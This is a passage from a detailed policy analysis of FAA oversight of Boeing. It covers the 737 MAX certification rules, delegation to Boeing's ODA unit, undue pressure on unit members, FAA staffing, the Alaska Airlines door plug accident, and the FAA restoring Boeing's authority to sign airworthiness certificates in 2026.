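Safety regulations get stricter over time, and the rule determines which version a modified aircraft has to meet. Anything the company changes, and anything the change affects, must meet the regulations in force on the date it applies. Everything else can stay as the FAA approved it, which for some parts of the 737 was in 1967. The company can also ask to use an older regulation for something it has changed if meeting the newer one would add little safety or be impractical. The FAA requires a new certificate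 only when the changes in design, power, thrust or weight are so extensive that it would have to re-examine nearly the whole aircraft.

In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was "a significant product level change", so current regulations became the starting point. Boeing then negotiated final terms with exceptions to about 40 of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had applied the rule for changed aircraft correctly, and that the rule and its guidance were at fault. The guidance on when an aircraft needs a new certificate focuses on large structural changes and does not count new software, or a new role for the pilots, as substantial. Boeing could therefore give software more control over the tail without coming any closer to needing a new certificate.

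People missed interactions under the rule because they applied it to one change at a time, and because it covered the parts a change affected but not the parts the change relied on, such as the sensors that fed MCAS. Members of the panel proposed a small amendment that would also require companies to examine the areas "affecting a change".

The cockpit alarms are another example. The MAX did not meet every part of the latest regulation on alerting the crew. A related regulation requires that trained pilots be able to safely use the cockpit equipment, including several systems at once, but Boeing and the FAA applied it to only part of the aircraft. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to this regulation, and nobody designed MCAS tests to examine how pilots would cope with it. Separate approvals covered the sensors, the alarms and the software, but nobody assessed what pilots would face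 if one false reading set off the alarms and MCAS together.

The panel pointed out that the rule was meant to work the other way round. Reviewers should assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the company shows that it doesn't.

Modifying an approved aircraft is normal, and Airbus has amended the certificate for its A320 family 43 times. The Special Committee argued that the practice improves safety because better models replace ageing ones sooner. It asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new certificate would have made the MAX safer, and the experts all said no. Many of them worked for the FAA or the industry, but their answer seems right about the sensors, because a new certificate would also have allowed a single sensor as long as Boeing rated an MCAS failure below catastrophic. Their answer is less convincing about the alarms, since a new aircraft would have had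 to meet the current alerting regulation or obtain an exemption from it.

### The 787 batteries

The Boeing 787 was a new design, so it shows the benefits and limits of a new certificate. Boeing's unit worked on its certification, which the FAA completed in 2011. FAA staff recognised early that the aircraft's large lithium-ion batteries were novel and wrote special conditions for them.

In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and a battery on another 787 failed nine days later. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. In November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported that overheating from a short circuit in one cell had spread to the others, which Boeing's safety assessment had assumed would not happen. The board also found FAA oversight inadequate and, according to the House staff's summary, found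 that both the FAA and Boeing's unit members had failed to identify critical deficiencies.

The FAA let the 787 fly again in April 2013, after Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel case vented to the outside. This dealt with the battery, but it did not lead the FAA to check manufacturers' assumptions much more closely, at least not in time for the MAX. The board's report came out two years before the FAA accepted the detailed plans for the MAX, whose safety assessment also depended on an assumption that nobody had tested properly. The FAA had recognised that the 787's battery was new and had written special conditions for it, but these could only help if someone challenged the evidence that the design met them.

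### What Congress has told the FAA to delegate

Members of Congress had doubts about delegation long before the MAX. In 1973 Representative Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". A review left the system unchanged, and the Special Committee notes that Congress later instructed the FAA to expand its use of delegation in the agency's 2012 and 2018 reauthorization acts. The 2018 act called for "full utilization" but also required the FAA to set up a central office to oversee company units.

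After the crashes, the Special Committee warned against dismantling the system, and Congress kept it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 removed the requirement for full utilization, gave the FAA a say over new unit members and added protections for them. It also amended section 44702(d) of Title 49 to limit what the FAA may hand over.

The FAA must now review and validate a manufacturer's assumptions about human factors, meaning how people will notice and respond to what the aircraft does, before it delegates certain approvals on a large airliner. These approvals are findings of compliance and reviews of safety assessments for features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA may skip this step for routine tasks. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command.

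This limit would have applied to MCAS. Boeing rated an erroneous activation as hazardous in extreme manoeuvres, so FAA staff would have had to examine the four-second assumption before handing the system over. They might have accepted it, since it came from the FAA's own guidance. Boeing still proposes the hazard classification, so a feature it rates as major could fall outside the limit unless FAA staff dispute the rating. Once FAA staff have validated the assumptions, they can delegate the rest. The act specifies what the FAA must check first but sets no ceiling on the share it delegates.

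The FAA has since loosened its control over approving finished aircraft, which is separate from approving designs. In November 2019 it took over issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, and said it would keep the job until Boeing had, among other things, "fully functional quality control" (AIN, 2019). From 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787 again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks, according to AVweb's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again*. This is a fairly modest step, because the question at that stage is whether an aircraft matches a design the FAA has already approved. Alternating weeks also lets the FAA check Boeing's inspections by comparing the defects that each side's inspectors find.

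### Whether the FAA delegated too much

The history of MCAS mostly supports the Joint Authorities Technical Review's view that heavy delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged. The FAA kept the approval of MCAS for most of the programme, but the engineers who were supposed to certify it did not know that Boeing had made it four times as powerful. The share of plans that the FAA delegates is also a poor measure of risk, because a plan for cabin fittings counts as much as one for flight controls. If the FAA had kept all 93 plans with the same staff, its engineers would have had less time for each, including the one that covered MCAS.

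But the extent of delegation affects how engaged the FAA can be. The same panel reported that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they were too little involved in the work. An agency might lose little by delegating heavily on one aircraft, yet find after several that its engineers no longer know enough to choose which items to retain next. The panel's finding is therefore more reliable for a single programme than for decades of delegation.

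The stronger criticism is that the FAA handed over approval of MCAS, a critical system, on the basis of an outdated description. Keeping more plans overall would not have corrected that. The panel's remedy, which had a better chance of working, was for the FAA to consider objective criteria for its involvement and to apply them again whenever a company revised its design. MCAS would then have gone back to the FAA's engineers after the March 2016 redesign, if Boeing had told them about it.

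## Pressure on employees who sign for the government

Several members of Boeing's unit could have told the FAA what it did not know about MCAS. But Boeing, whose work they judged, also hired them, paid them and decided whom to lay off when work ran short.

### Who controls a unit member's career

Many unit members do two jobs. As Boeing engineers, they may help colleagues work out how to prove that a part meets a rule, and later decide for the FAA whether that proof is good enough. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that, in a 2016 company survey, unit members said this double role could cause confusion and lead to undue pressure, meaning interference by managers or colleagues with their decisions for the FAA.

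Richard Kucera, a former engineer at GE Aviation, described a sharper version of the conflict to Senate staff. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), he had to conduct tests of the GE9X engine for the FAA and also prepare the engines to pass them, which he said "would cross a line that should not be crossed". This is one man's account, but if it is right, GE had asked him to evaluate his own work.

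The House report and the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* (2024), written by a panel that Congress ordered after the crashes, show who makes the main decisions about engineers in Boeing's unit.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the candidate | Boeing |
| Approving the candidate | The FAA since January 2022, Boeing before that |
| Salary, promotion and assignments | Boeing |
| Ranking for furloughs, when Boeing sends staff home without pay | Boeing |
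| Yearly audit of the engineer's work for the FAA | Boeing, with the engineer's company supervisor taking part |
| Taking away the authority to sign | The FAA, which seldom does so |

The FAA can be slow to use its power to remove people. Under the older system of individual designees, the agency began to worry about one engineer's work in 1997 but did not end the appointment until January 2001. A Boeing supervisor can reward or punish an engineer at the next pay review, so at least in the short run, a unit member has more to fear from annoying Boeing than from annoying the FAA.

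Boeing also paid many of the individual designees who came before the ODA, but the FAA appointed those engineers itself. A former Boeing safety engineer who worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there."

### How a disagreement reaches the FAA

While Boeing was certifying the MAX, a disagreement could go through five stages if a unit member thought the evidence for a part was too weak to justify approval.

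1. The unit member tells the design team, which can produce better evidence, change the part or argue.
2. If the team argues, its manager may ask the unit member to justify the refusal.
3. The unit member takes the problem to an adviser inside Boeing's unit, the required first stop.
4. Boeing's advisers and managers pass the issue to the FAA office that oversees the company. A unit member could contact that office directly only with a technical question about one of the FAA's documented ways of showing compliance.
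5. FAA specialists give their view, and FAA managers can overrule them. FAA staff told the expert panel about cases in which managers had reached an agreement with Boeing that overrode both the specialists and the unit member, without consulting either.

FAA experts were getting a lot of questions from Boeing's designees, so the agency wanted the company to filter them in the middle stages. But the people doing the filtering worked for Boeing, and the FAA could not see what they had held back.

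When an engineer refuses to sign, somebody has to respond. Many concerns never lead to a refusal because they do not involve a clear breach of a rule. House staff found no requirement that unit members report such concerns to the FAA, so an engineer who was uneasy about a design that seemed to comply could tell colleagues, accept their answer and sign.

### Two warnings that stayed inside Boeing

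MCAS worked against the pilot on a test flight in June 2016. The unit member who had earlier asked about the single sensor looked at the flight data and recommended that Boeing log the behaviour as a formal problem. Another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was false. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", which both crashes showed to be wrong.

According to the minutes of a Boeing review meeting on 22 June, there was "no real requirement violation". The participants thought that if a sensor failed, other systems would react and the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison, so they decided not to redesign MCAS for that case. Boeing made a minor adjustment and planned no further test flights. It later told the committee that its engineers and pilots had judged that crews could manage repeated activations with familiar techniques.

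No one in these records threatens the unit member. The engineer raised the concern through Boeing's own process, colleagues with relevant knowledge answered it, and the meeting asked whether the design broke a requirement, which is the usual question in certification. Protection from retaliation would probably have changed nothing. It would have helped if someone outside the project had checked the claim that MCAS would shut itself down.

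The other warning concerned an alert that should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing knew this in 2017, and so did a unit member, who did not tell the FAA. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the faulty alert without telling its customers.

The alert did not count as safety-critical. A working one would not have told pilots how to stop MCAS, but it would have pointed them to the faulty sensor that started the trouble on both flights. The unit member's silence is also harder to excuse than the decision of the June 2016 meeting, because recognising the problem took no difficult engineering judgement. Every aircraft Boeing delivered had to match the design the FAA had approved, and these did not.

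### How many unit members report pressure

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and four in five of that group had encountered it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents blamed heavy workloads and tight schedules as well as their dual role. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

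The 39 percent comes to about 200 people. They may not represent the whole unit, because employees with a grievance are more likely to fill in a survey. The House staff also sometimes describe the respondents as having experienced undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived there might be some. But even if nobody else in the unit of about 1,500 felt any pressure, 200 people would be 13 percent of it, which is a lot for a group whose independence the system relies on.

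When he testified in October 2019, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised another survey result, that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. If nearly everyone knows how to report pressure but 29 percent are afraid to, more training in the reporting process will not solve the problem. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee that they had known about the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant issue.

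The FAA did its own interviews between May and July 2021, speaking to 32 of about 1,400 unit members. Of those, 35 percent (11 people, according to BloombergQuint) reported problems, including pressure and difficulty in being open with the regulator. If the FAA had chosen the 32 at random, the share of all members who would report problems could plausibly have been anywhere from a fifth to a half. Ian Won, the acting head of the FAA office that oversees Boeing, wrote to the company on 19 August that the problems "indicate the environment does not support independence", according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*.

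The details in the interviews are more useful than the percentage. One unit member had to sit down with a manager and explain a refusal to approve something, and indicated that the company then looked for another employee in the unit. Another described managers' dismay when engineers found faults that could delay deliveries. CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern* quotes the FAA letter that contains both accounts.

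Searching for another signer is more worrying than asking for an explanation, since a manager who asks for one may only want to understand the problem. If a company with well over a thousand signers can take a rejected document to someone else, one engineer's refusal does not block approval, however well the rules protect that engineer.

Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Won planned an anonymous survey of the whole unit. Boeing supported the plan, sent the FAA's early results for internal review, and reminded its managers to respect the unit's independence.

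The expert panel conducted the most thorough review. It first met in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. It held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA employees, from line workers to a member of Boeing's board. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Seven of the findings were about the ODA, and most of the others were about Boeing's wider safety management.

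The panel did not report what percentage of unit members were under pressure, so its work cannot show whether the pressure became less common after 2016. Boeing arranged the interviews, and some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. This was more likely to make people cautious than to make them exaggerate, so the complaints the panel heard deserve some weight.

Boeing and the FAA asked different questions of very different samples, so the fall from 39 percent in 2016 to 35 percent in 2021 does not show that pressure eased. The surveys do indicate that a substantial minority of unit members felt pressure before the crashes and that some still did several years later.

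### What Boeing and the government changed

Before it certified the MAX, the FAA had investigated cases in which Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had represented the company instead. In a settlement in December 2015, Boeing agreed that the two people in charge of its certification unit would not advocate for the company. Boeing's survey, in which 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure, came eleven months later.

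After the crashes, Congress brought back parts of the older system. The December 2020 act gave the FAA a say over new unit members and required it to assign safety advisers who would supervise members and talk to them directly. It also gave employees of aircraft manufacturers and their contractors and suppliers whistleblower protections similar to those airline staff already had. The advisers deal with the filtering inside Boeing if the FAA has enough of them. In early 2021, the FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers for about 1,500 unit members, or 60 each, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

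Boeing, too, made changes. In 2021 it moved management of the unit away from the design engineers and the business divisions, so that unit members would no longer answer to people with a schedule to meet. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser to whom unit members could take concerns about their work. It also trained staff on interference and offered incentive pay to keep people in the unit.

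In August 2020 the FAA had also just proposed two penalties against Boeing, totalling $1.25 million, partly for allegedly putting undue pressure on unit members at its South Carolina plant, according to a letter from Senator Cantwell's office (2020). Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $1.2 million over the South Carolina allegations. This was only slightly more than the discount it had promised Southwest on a single MAX if pilots needed simulator training, so the fine was unlikely to change how a manager weighed a delay.

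Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reported that the FAA later renewed Boeing's delegation for three years instead of the usual five, and asked the company to prevent interference with unit members even when their concerns threatened a schedule or a budget. The shorter renewal was probably the more serious warning, because Boeing would struggle to certify and deliver aircraft on time without its unit.

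### How a supervisor can still retaliate

The expert panel judged that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. It was particularly concerned about salary and furlough ranking. A supervisor who is unhappy with an engineer's refusal to sign can give the engineer a smaller pay rise or a lower furlough ranking and cite other reasons. Unit members also told the panel that managers had begun to treat them differently and that their assignments had been changed without their asking.

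The reorganisation was only partly carried out. Some unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones, and none of the written procedures that the panel reviewed described the new structure. Boeing's required yearly audit of each engineer's performance for the FAA is another weak point, because the company supervisor who controls the engineer's pay and career takes part. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider excluding these supervisors from the audit.

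When the panel asked Boeing for data on whether its measures to reduce the pressure were working, Boeing produced none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the results. The measures may have helped a great deal, but without data neither Boeing nor the FAA could tell.

The new rules also made some engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with unit members at all, and some people saw an ordinary argument over evidence as interference once it became heated. This matters because a good unit member can help a design team early on, when mistakes are cheaper to fix. The panel wanted Boeing to make clear that unit members could mentor colleagues and help them prepare evidence without anyone breaking the rules on interference.

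### Complaints that waited more than a year

When a unit member reports interference, Boeing investigates and sends its conclusion to the FAA, which accepts or rejects it. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) covers 34 allegations that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. Another 15 had been open at the FAA for more than a year, including two for more than two years.

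Boeing and the FAA both caused delays. Boeing used to take almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. After updating its procedures in June 2023, it did so within seven days, but it still left out details the FAA needed, so the agency had to write back and wait. The FAA had told companies in September 2022 what to report, but then did not enforce the requirement that Boeing give key details. A year later, the FAA added another layer of review to make its decisions more consistent, which raised its own time limit from 30 days to 75, still far less than the average case took.

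A slow response to a complaint can do nearly as much harm as a wrong one. A unit member who complains in January may go through that year's pay review, and possibly the next, before the FAA decides whether the supervisor did anything wrong. Colleagues who see this have little reason to come forward.

Thirty-four allegations is also a small number compared with the roughly 200 people who perceived pressure in 2016. Conditions may have improved, or people may not be reporting. The panel's interviews give some support to the second explanation. Boeing employees doubted that the company's internal reporting system, Speak Up, was really anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but a unit member's manager may be the source of the pressure.

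The backlog also affected decisions about delegation. In August 2023 FAA managers asked to let Boeing's unit issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 and 787 again. They thought unit members were most likely to be pressured at the final inspection, because Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without the certificate. But they did not know that colleagues elsewhere in the FAA were still investigating complaints of undue pressure. The FAA had not granted the request when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024.

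The FAA accepted the inspector general's recommendations. It promised to enforce the reporting requirements by the end of March 2025. By 30 September 2025, it would also examine its own delays and set specific criteria for Boeing to meet before getting the authority back. On 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This limits the risk of pressure because, for half the time, the inspector does not depend on Boeing for a salary.

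### Whether integrity and expertise are enough

Defenders of delegation argue that most unit members are honest engineers who know the aircraft better than any official could. The evidence largely supports them. Most respondents to the 2016 survey did not report undue pressure. The unit members in the House committee's records noticed the weakness of the single sensor and the danger of repeated activation years before the crashes. The expert panel found that FAA staff worked so well with unit members that they sometimes asked them about matters outside the members' authority, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers.

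A system that relies on integrity has to give honest people somewhere to take their doubts. The unit member who had doubts in June 2016 took them to other Boeing engineers. Expertise can also be a weakness when all the experts learned from the same company. Boeing's engineers knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did, and most of them accepted the four-second reaction time. An outsider who knew less might have asked for the evidence sooner.

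The advantage in expertise may also be shrinking. Many senior staff left or retired during the pandemic, and the panel heard that experienced people were leaving Boeing's unit and that the company was not replacing them. It heard of a similar problem among FAA staff who oversee the unit. A newer engineer has less product knowledge and probably finds it harder to refuse a senior manager.

The investigators disagree about how much the FAA should expect from these employees. House staff wanted them to watch for problems on the agency's behalf and to have easier ways to report any worry about a design. The panel told the FAA to stop pressing unit members for information beyond the approvals they are authorised to make, because such requests require them to report on matters that are the responsibility of Boeing or the FAA. The two positions are compatible if unit members are free to volunteer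 concerns but the FAA does not use them as informants.

Moving decisions about pay and furloughs from project managers to the unit's managers would be a sensible next step, although Boeing would still employ everyone involved. The FAA could remove the conflict entirely only by hiring the engineers itself, but they would then lose the familiarity with Boeing's work that makes them useful. For something like the ten-second test, a better remedy is to require the company to send the FAA any result that contradicts an assumption in its safety analysis. Boeing would then have the duty to report, and no single engineer would have to bypass colleagues to do so.

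## What the regulator can still see and check

A duty to report bad test results would help only if someone at the FAA had time to read them and knew enough to see why they mattered. During the MAX programme, most of that work was the responsibility of the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in Seattle, the largest of the FAA offices that supervise company units.

### One office with two jobs

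The office's engineers examine retained items and decide whether Boeing's evidence is good enough. They also supervise Boeing's unit by auditing it, reviewing its procedures and answering its technical questions.

Work on retained items tends to displace audits. When an engineer is late with a retained item, Boeing's schedule slips and its managers soon complain to FAA managers. Nobody complains about a hasty audit, and a mistake it should have caught may stay hidden for years.

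According to the House Transportation Committee, three unions warned the FAA in February 2017, a month before it certified the MAX, that the office concentrated on Boeing's certification needs and did "not allocate significant resources to oversight". They also objected to a planned reorganisation, which they said would cut engineers' involvement by 60 percent and rely more on audits after approval. They thought these audits were unlikely to find an unsafe feature. The FAA reorganised that July, too late to affect the certification of MCAS.

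Unions have an interest in arguing for more staff, but the Department of Transportation OIG also found in 2021 that the office's engineers were struggling to balance the two jobs. The auditors attributed this to an organisational culture "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

When FAA staff did supervise company units, they often reported paperwork errors instead of problems that could disable a critical system, according to an earlier inspector general audit cited in the House report. They had little guidance on where the risks lay. The inspector general also warned in November 2011 that the FAA had not properly trained its engineers for their new enforcement role and that some offices were not dealing with unit members who performed badly.

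### How many people supervise Boeing

Reviewers counted the office's staff three times in less than two years and got similar totals. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported 45 employees in October 2019, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. In June 2020 the inspector general reported 42, including 23 engineers who did both jobs and three inspectors who did oversight. The 2021 audit reported 47.

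The 45 FAA employees and the roughly 1,500 members of Boeing's unit are not directly comparable, though critics often cite the ratio of one to 33. The 45 include project managers and support staff but not the FAA specialists and test pilots in other offices who also worked on the MAX. Many of the 1,500 are not full-time approvers and spend much of their week on ordinary Boeing engineering.

Hours are a better measure. If each of the 23 engineers works 1,800 hours a year and spends half of them on supervision, the sum is:

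23 × 900 hours ÷ 1,500 unit members ≈ 14 hours per member per year

That is less than two working days, and it also has to cover audits of the unit as a whole. The figure assumes an even split, which overstates the time for oversight if certification usually comes first. Fourteen hours might be plenty for someone who approves seat brackets, but it is very little for someone who approves flight-control software, so the office needs to know which members to watch. The inspector general also found that the FAA had no comprehensive way of working out how many staff it needed to supervise company units.

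The office was short of experience as well as time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, the 737, 747, 767, 777 and 787, and that some were new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness work. The panel doubted that the office had enough expertise to approve the items the FAA had kept, let alone supervise the rest. Retaining an approval is a weak safeguard if the engineer responsible for it has never assessed a similar system.

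### Whether delegation wears away knowledge

Engineers learn what can go wrong in a safety analysis by working through many of them. When the FAA delegates an analysis, a Boeing employee does that work, and the FAA engineer may see only a summary. New FAA engineers then miss the training their older colleagues had. If they delegate more because they feel unsure, the next group will know even less.

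The conditions for this existed at Boeing. The inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification activities on the MAX in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, leaving 12 for the agency's own engineers. Those engineers could not easily get practice on other companies' aircraft either, because in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own products.

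The Joint Authorities Technical Review's remark about the engineers' lack of technical insight is still the most direct evidence that knowledge had suffered. The panel was well placed to judge, but it hedged the remark and had studied only one project.

An FAA staff survey produced more dramatic results but is somewhat less useful. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, ran it for the FAA's safety branch between October 2019 and February 2020. Among respondents in aircraft certification, 56 percent thought outside pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Among respondents across the whole branch, 52 percent thought it lacked the resources and staff for safety, and 43 percent did not believe the FAA delegated appropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at a knife fight "with Nerf weapons". However, only 1,814 of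 7,147 people replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply. Many respondents also had nothing to do with Boeing.

In other comments, employees complained that companies went up the chain of command until they got the answer they wanted, and that the FAA chose managers without regard to technical skill. In those cases the FAA's experts knew enough but their superiors overruled them, so more or better-trained engineers would not have changed the outcome.

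Other evidence suggests that the FAA's engineers had kept much of their knowledge. After interviewing unit members in 2021, the agency complained that Boeing had appointed people who lacked the required expertise and were often "not meeting FAA expectations", according to HeraldNet. Staff who could no longer judge technical work would have had trouble noticing that. Any loss of knowledge is probably worst in new fields, such as software that takes over part of the pilot's job, where an engineer's early training helps least.

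Retirement and recruitment could produce a similar pattern without delegation. Manufacturers pay more than the FAA, and the 2024 expert panel linked a loss of FAA engineers to the pandemic, as Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reports. In March 2026 the department's deputy inspector general, Mitch Behm, told a House hearing that inspector shortages made it difficult to carry out all the required inspections and "retain institutional knowledge", according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). He was describing inspectors across the agency, so his testimony is weak evidence about certification engineers in Seattle. The three headcounts also leave the cause uncertain, because they don't separate engineers who left from posts the FAA never filled.

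Unions, auditors and foreign regulators all reported the staff shortage, so it is well established. It is plausible, but much less certain, that delegation itself erodes expertise. The FAA could guard against this with fairly little effort by keeping a few ordinary items on every project as training, including some that its risk rules would normally delegate. This would cause Boeing some delay.

### The door plug

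The FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories was tested separately, after the agency had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new aircraft from Boeing's unit. It did so for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, following repeated defects on the 787 production line.

| Period | Who signed for a new 737 MAX | Who signed for a new 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 November 2019 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |
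| To 14 February 2022 | FAA | Boeing's unit |
| To 28 September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| To 19 July 2026 | Boeing's unit and the FAA, in alternate weeks | The same |
| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to repair damaged rivets nearby. A photograph taken after the repair shows the plug closed, with retaining bolts missing from all three visible positions.

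Boeing had delivered the aircraft at the end of October 2023, when only FAA employees could certify a MAX, so the FAA itself had certified an aircraft with missing bolts. In a finished cabin a wall panel covers the door plug, and an inspector at the end of the line would have had no reason to remove the panel. Still, the case shows how little the FAA gained by taking over the final signature. FAA inspectors have no sales targets and are much harder to hurry, but that doesn't help them find a mistake that was hidden behind a panel weeks earlier.

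The FAA grounded the affected aircraft, opened an investigation and capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 a month. It also audited Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the fuselage. Its auditors recorded 97 instances of noncompliance at Boeing and 21 at Spirit, according to Roll Call's *FAA's Whitaker says agency too hands off on Boeing* (2024). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that in 23 cases workers had not followed procedures or were not proficient at the task. In June 2024 Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" before the accident.

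By the time he testified, the agency had put more inspectors in the factories. In February it had given Boeing 90 days to write a plan for improving quality, which Boeing delivered on 30 May. A year after the accident, Whitaker described weekly meetings with Boeing about its performance data and an "unprecedented number of unannounced audits", and promised that the closer oversight was "here to stay" (FAA statement, January 2025).

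The production cap probably gave the FAA more leverage than any of these. Before the crashes, the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. At that rate, each month in which Boeing built four fewer aircraft would cost it roughly $50 million to $60 million, at least if it could otherwise have built them.

### What the audits missed

The FAA carried out more than 300 production audits of Boeing and its suppliers over fiscal years 2021 to 2023. Its policy required 54, or 18 a year for Boeing and its suppliers combined. The DOT Office of Inspector General nevertheless concluded in October 2024 that the agency's methods for finding and fixing Boeing's production problems were not effective.

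Final assembly alone involves more than 2,400 processes on the 737 and 4,400 on the 787. Even if each of the 300 audits had examined a different process, the FAA would have covered less than 5 percent of them in three years. A small sample can still work if inspectors choose it well, but they mostly relied on their own experience and whatever was happening on the floor that day. They usually visited during the first shift from Monday to Friday, although Boeing does some jobs, such as pressurising the aircraft, on other shifts. The FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so managers could not tell which processes inspectors had not checked.

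Inspectors also had to label each fault as isolated or systemic, using definitions that the auditors called vague and circular. Boeing must find the underlying cause of a systemic fault but only has to correct an isolated one. Of 107 faults in inspection and testing at the 737 plant, inspectors called three systemic. They labelled one problem with work instructions as isolated even though Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft.

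One example is the 787's fuselage, which Boeing assembles from seven large sections. A manufacturer is supposed to check the first part off a production line against every design requirement, and to repeat this "first article inspection" until the part passes. Only one of the seven sections had a completed inspection on record. One supplier did not attempt the inspection until the 534th section it made. In another inspection, 99 percent of the features a supplier measured failed. The FAA manager overseeing 787 production did not know that Boeing was using sections without completed inspections, and Boeing had not realised how many there were.

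The section that passed was the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. Seven sections are too few to prove much, but we would expect this result if the inspections work. Checking the inspections would also have taken the FAA almost no effort, because Boeing and its suppliers were already supposed to produce the paperwork.

Boeing itself disclosed about 63 percent of the nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance that the FAA handled in those three years. This is partly good news, because the FAA waives penalties for companies that promptly report and fix inadvertent violations, and the policy evidently encourages reporting. But the figure also means that most of what the agency knew about faults in Boeing's production came from Boeing.

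The FAA gave itself until September 2027 to make the database improvements the inspector general had recommended, and until March 2028 to train inspectors on the changes.

### How Boeing got its signature back

The FAA official who drafted the August 2023 request to let Boeing sign for its own aircraft again cited steady improvement in quality. But when the inspector general analyzed the official's own data from 737 inspections, the average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 each month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three more per aircraft by the end. Some of the increase may have come from inspectors getting better at finding faults, but the data did not show improvement. For the 787, the FAA had completed only three inspections before the request.

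When the auditors asked what standard Boeing had to meet, the FAA said it had criteria but could not produce them. It pointed instead to Boeing's own approach to showing that its production was stable and free of undue pressure. Senator Cantwell noted in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) that the request came in the same month that Spirit shipped the fuselage of the Alaska Airlines aircraft to Renton.

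After the door plug accident, Whitaker promised that the FAA would keep certifying every MAX itself (FAA's *Press Conference on Boeing’s Roadmap for Continuous Improvement*). It did so until 29 September 2025, when the FAA and Boeing began certifying the planes in alternate weeks. The change came a day before the agency's own deadline for setting specific criteria. The FAA (2025) said that the change followed a thorough review of production quality and would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. Airways reported that early in 2026 the FAA's new head, Bryan Bedford, still thought that Boeing "needs to do more".

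On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could sign airworthiness certificates for all new MAXs and 787s from the following Monday. The agency explained that over eight months it and Boeing had made "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when each signed. It did not publish the figures or say how close they had to be.

Even without the figures, this was a far better test than the one in 2023, because the FAA compared Boeing's inspectors with its own on the same production line. If Boeing built MAXs at the permitted rate of 42 a month, each side would have inspected about 170 of them. That is enough to show whether Boeing's inspectors overlook common defects, but a fault on one aircraft in 1,000 would probably not have turned up in either group. Both sides could also miss the same hidden fault and still get matching results. And Boeing's inspectors knew that the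 FAA was comparing them with its own staff, which gave them a good reason to be careful that they no longer have.

The FAA says it will continue its audits and inspections and will monitor quality trends and Boeing's safety culture. Bedford told Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, that the aim was to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process" without softening the rules. He also wants inspectors to spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The door plug case supports this, because an inspector present when workers closed the plug could have seen that the bolts were missing. The plan depends on the FAA keeping inspectors in the factories when budgets are tight.

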